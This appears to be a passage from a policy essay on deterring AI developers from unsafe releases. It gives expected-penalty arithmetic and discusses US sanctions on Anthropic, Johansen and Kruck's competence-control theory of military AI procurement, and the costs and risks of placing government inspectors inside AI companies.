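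If q fell from 0.5 to 0.25 in the worked example, the expected European penalty would drop to $112.5 million. That is less than the $125 million gain, so the developer would release early even though the law and the fine had not changed.

Yet this administration has punished a developer more severely than its predecessors did. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that the White House issued an executive order explicitly barring mandatory licensing of AI models. Soon afterward it put Anthropic's models under export controls, which critics called de facto licensing. So q is low when a company breaks a general safety rule but may be quite high when the administration considers the company a security problem.

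Unpredictable punishment that falls equally on careful and careless developers does not weaken deterrence, because it doesn't change what a developer gains by breaking a rule. Deterrence weakens if caution itself attracts punishment. Suppose a developer thinks that keeping strict limits on its models adds a 0.15 chance of a $900 million sanction, an expected loss of $135 million. Dropping the limits avoids that loss, which reduces the net expected penalty for carelessness from the original $225 million to $90 million. This is less than the $125 million gain, so the developer drops the limits. The Pentagon dispute was about who may use a model and for what, not about safety testing, but executives may not separate the two so clearly.

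### Competence and control

Governments might punish developers more readily if they needed them less. Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, address this problem with a version of competence-control theory, which concerns governments that work through outside experts. More competent experts produce better results but are harder to control, and tightening control reduces the independence and efficiency that made them worth using. Johansen and Kruck divide the resulting problems into shirking (poor effort) and slippage (developing or using technology in ways the state does not want). Feaver's definition of shirking covers both.

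Johansen and Kruck argue that how a government deals with companies depends on two pressures. Rapid technological change makes it value private competence, because officials cannot keep up, while strong competition with other countries makes it value control. Depending on the strength of each pressure, the government pools its resources with companies, leaves them mostly to regulate themselves, builds its own capacity to do without them, or buys from them under strict rules and sanctions. Johansen and Kruck trace all four approaches through American work on autonomous weapons.

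| Technological change | Geopolitical competition | Expected approach | US period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Moderate | Pooled resources | 1990s |
| Strong | Moderate | Self-regulation | 2000s to mid-2010s |
| Moderate | Strong | State's own capacity | Mid to late 2010s |
| Strong | Strong | Strict rules and sanctions | Early 2020s |

Each approach disappointed officials and led to the next. In the second period, for example, the Army treated Boeing almost as a partner in a huge program to build networks of crewed and uncrewed vehicles. The government had fewer skilled people than Boeing and struggled to oversee the work, and the Army eventually canceled the program. The Pentagon then tried to build more of its own expertise but could not compete with private companies for talent.

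The history fits the theory, though four periods in one country are a weak test. The fit is least convincing in the third period, the mid to late 2010s, when Johansen and Kruck treat technological change as moderate, partly because the number of AI patents stopped growing for a while. In those years, a program beat a Go champion for the first time, and researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Johansen and Kruck also date a doubling of training computation every 3.4 months to the early 2020s, but OpenAI reported that rate in 2018 for the years since 2012. If change was strong throughout, the theory would have predicted strict rules several years earlier.

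Both pressures are clearly strong in 2026, so the theory predicts strict rules and sanctions. The United States has the sanctions but few of the rules. Companies can learn what to avoid from a published rule, but the supply-chain label and the June order came with little warning. The Pentagon also put control ahead of competence when it removed models it had relied on, while the reported work with the National Security Agency suggests that another part of the government put competence first. The trade-off is easier when there are several capable suppliers, because the Pentagon could move its work to Anthropic's competitors. It would have less room to punish a developer whose model had no close substitute.

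### Inspectors inside companies

Government inspectors with permanent access to AI developers could catch problems that incident reports and pre-release tests miss, as embedded evaluators can. Unlike those evaluators, the inspectors would have legal authority and would not need the company's goodwill. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, whose owners, like AI developers, know far more about their equipment than any visitor could.

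Inspectors are worth paying for where the punishment is already large enough to influence a developer's decision. If inspectors raised the probability of detection from 0.5 to 0.8, the expected European penalty in the example would rise from $225 million to $360 million, and the fine would deter an early release even if q fell to 0.18. In California the expected penalty would rise from $250,000 to $400,000, which would still be too small to change the developer's decision.

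The first difficulty is finding qualified inspectors. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) assume that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, and that developers' incentives do not match the public interest. They recommend starting with broad principles, such as a duty to develop models safely, and having regulators and third parties watch closely how companies apply them. Specific rules are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. They argue that a regulator can judge whether a company's precautions are adequate before it knows enough to write detailed rules. This seems right, but judging whether a company's tests were adequate takes much more expertise than checking whether it filed a report on time, and people with that expertise could probably earn several times as much at the company.

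That salary gap also encourages capture, in which inspectors come to see things as the company does. An inspector who hopes to work there next year has a reason to be agreeable, and one who has sat among its engineers for years may simply trust them. For this reason, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long its inspectors stay at one plant. Rotation has a drawback in AI, because each new inspector needs months to learn a company's systems, which change in the meantime.

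Inspection can also delay useful work. If every release had to wait a month for an inspector's approval, the developer in the example would lose $125 million each time, and its customers would wait longer for improvements, including security fixes. Inspectors would cause much less delay if they could look at anything and stop only a few dangerous activities.

Political misuse of access is the hardest of these drawbacks to contain. An inspector would learn about unreleased models, security weaknesses and employees' private disagreements, and the officials he reports to might want to use that knowledge against a company that had criticized them or refused a contract. Lin found that the government had already retaliated against Anthropic for its views. The appeals court disagreed about the designation it reviewed, but the possibility that Lin is right could be enough to make a developer wary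 of letting inspectors in. Its staff would then write less down, so inspectors would see less.

A legislature could reduce this danger by placing the inspectors in a body that buys no AI and publishing the grounds on which they can stop work. It could let companies appeal to a court before a penalty takes effect, unless the danger is immediate, and make it a crime for inspectors to pass what they learn to officials who award contracts. These limits would slow punishment, which would reduce q a little in urgent cases. They would probably increase d by more, because engineers are more likely to speak openly to an inspector who cannot share what they say with the Pentagon.
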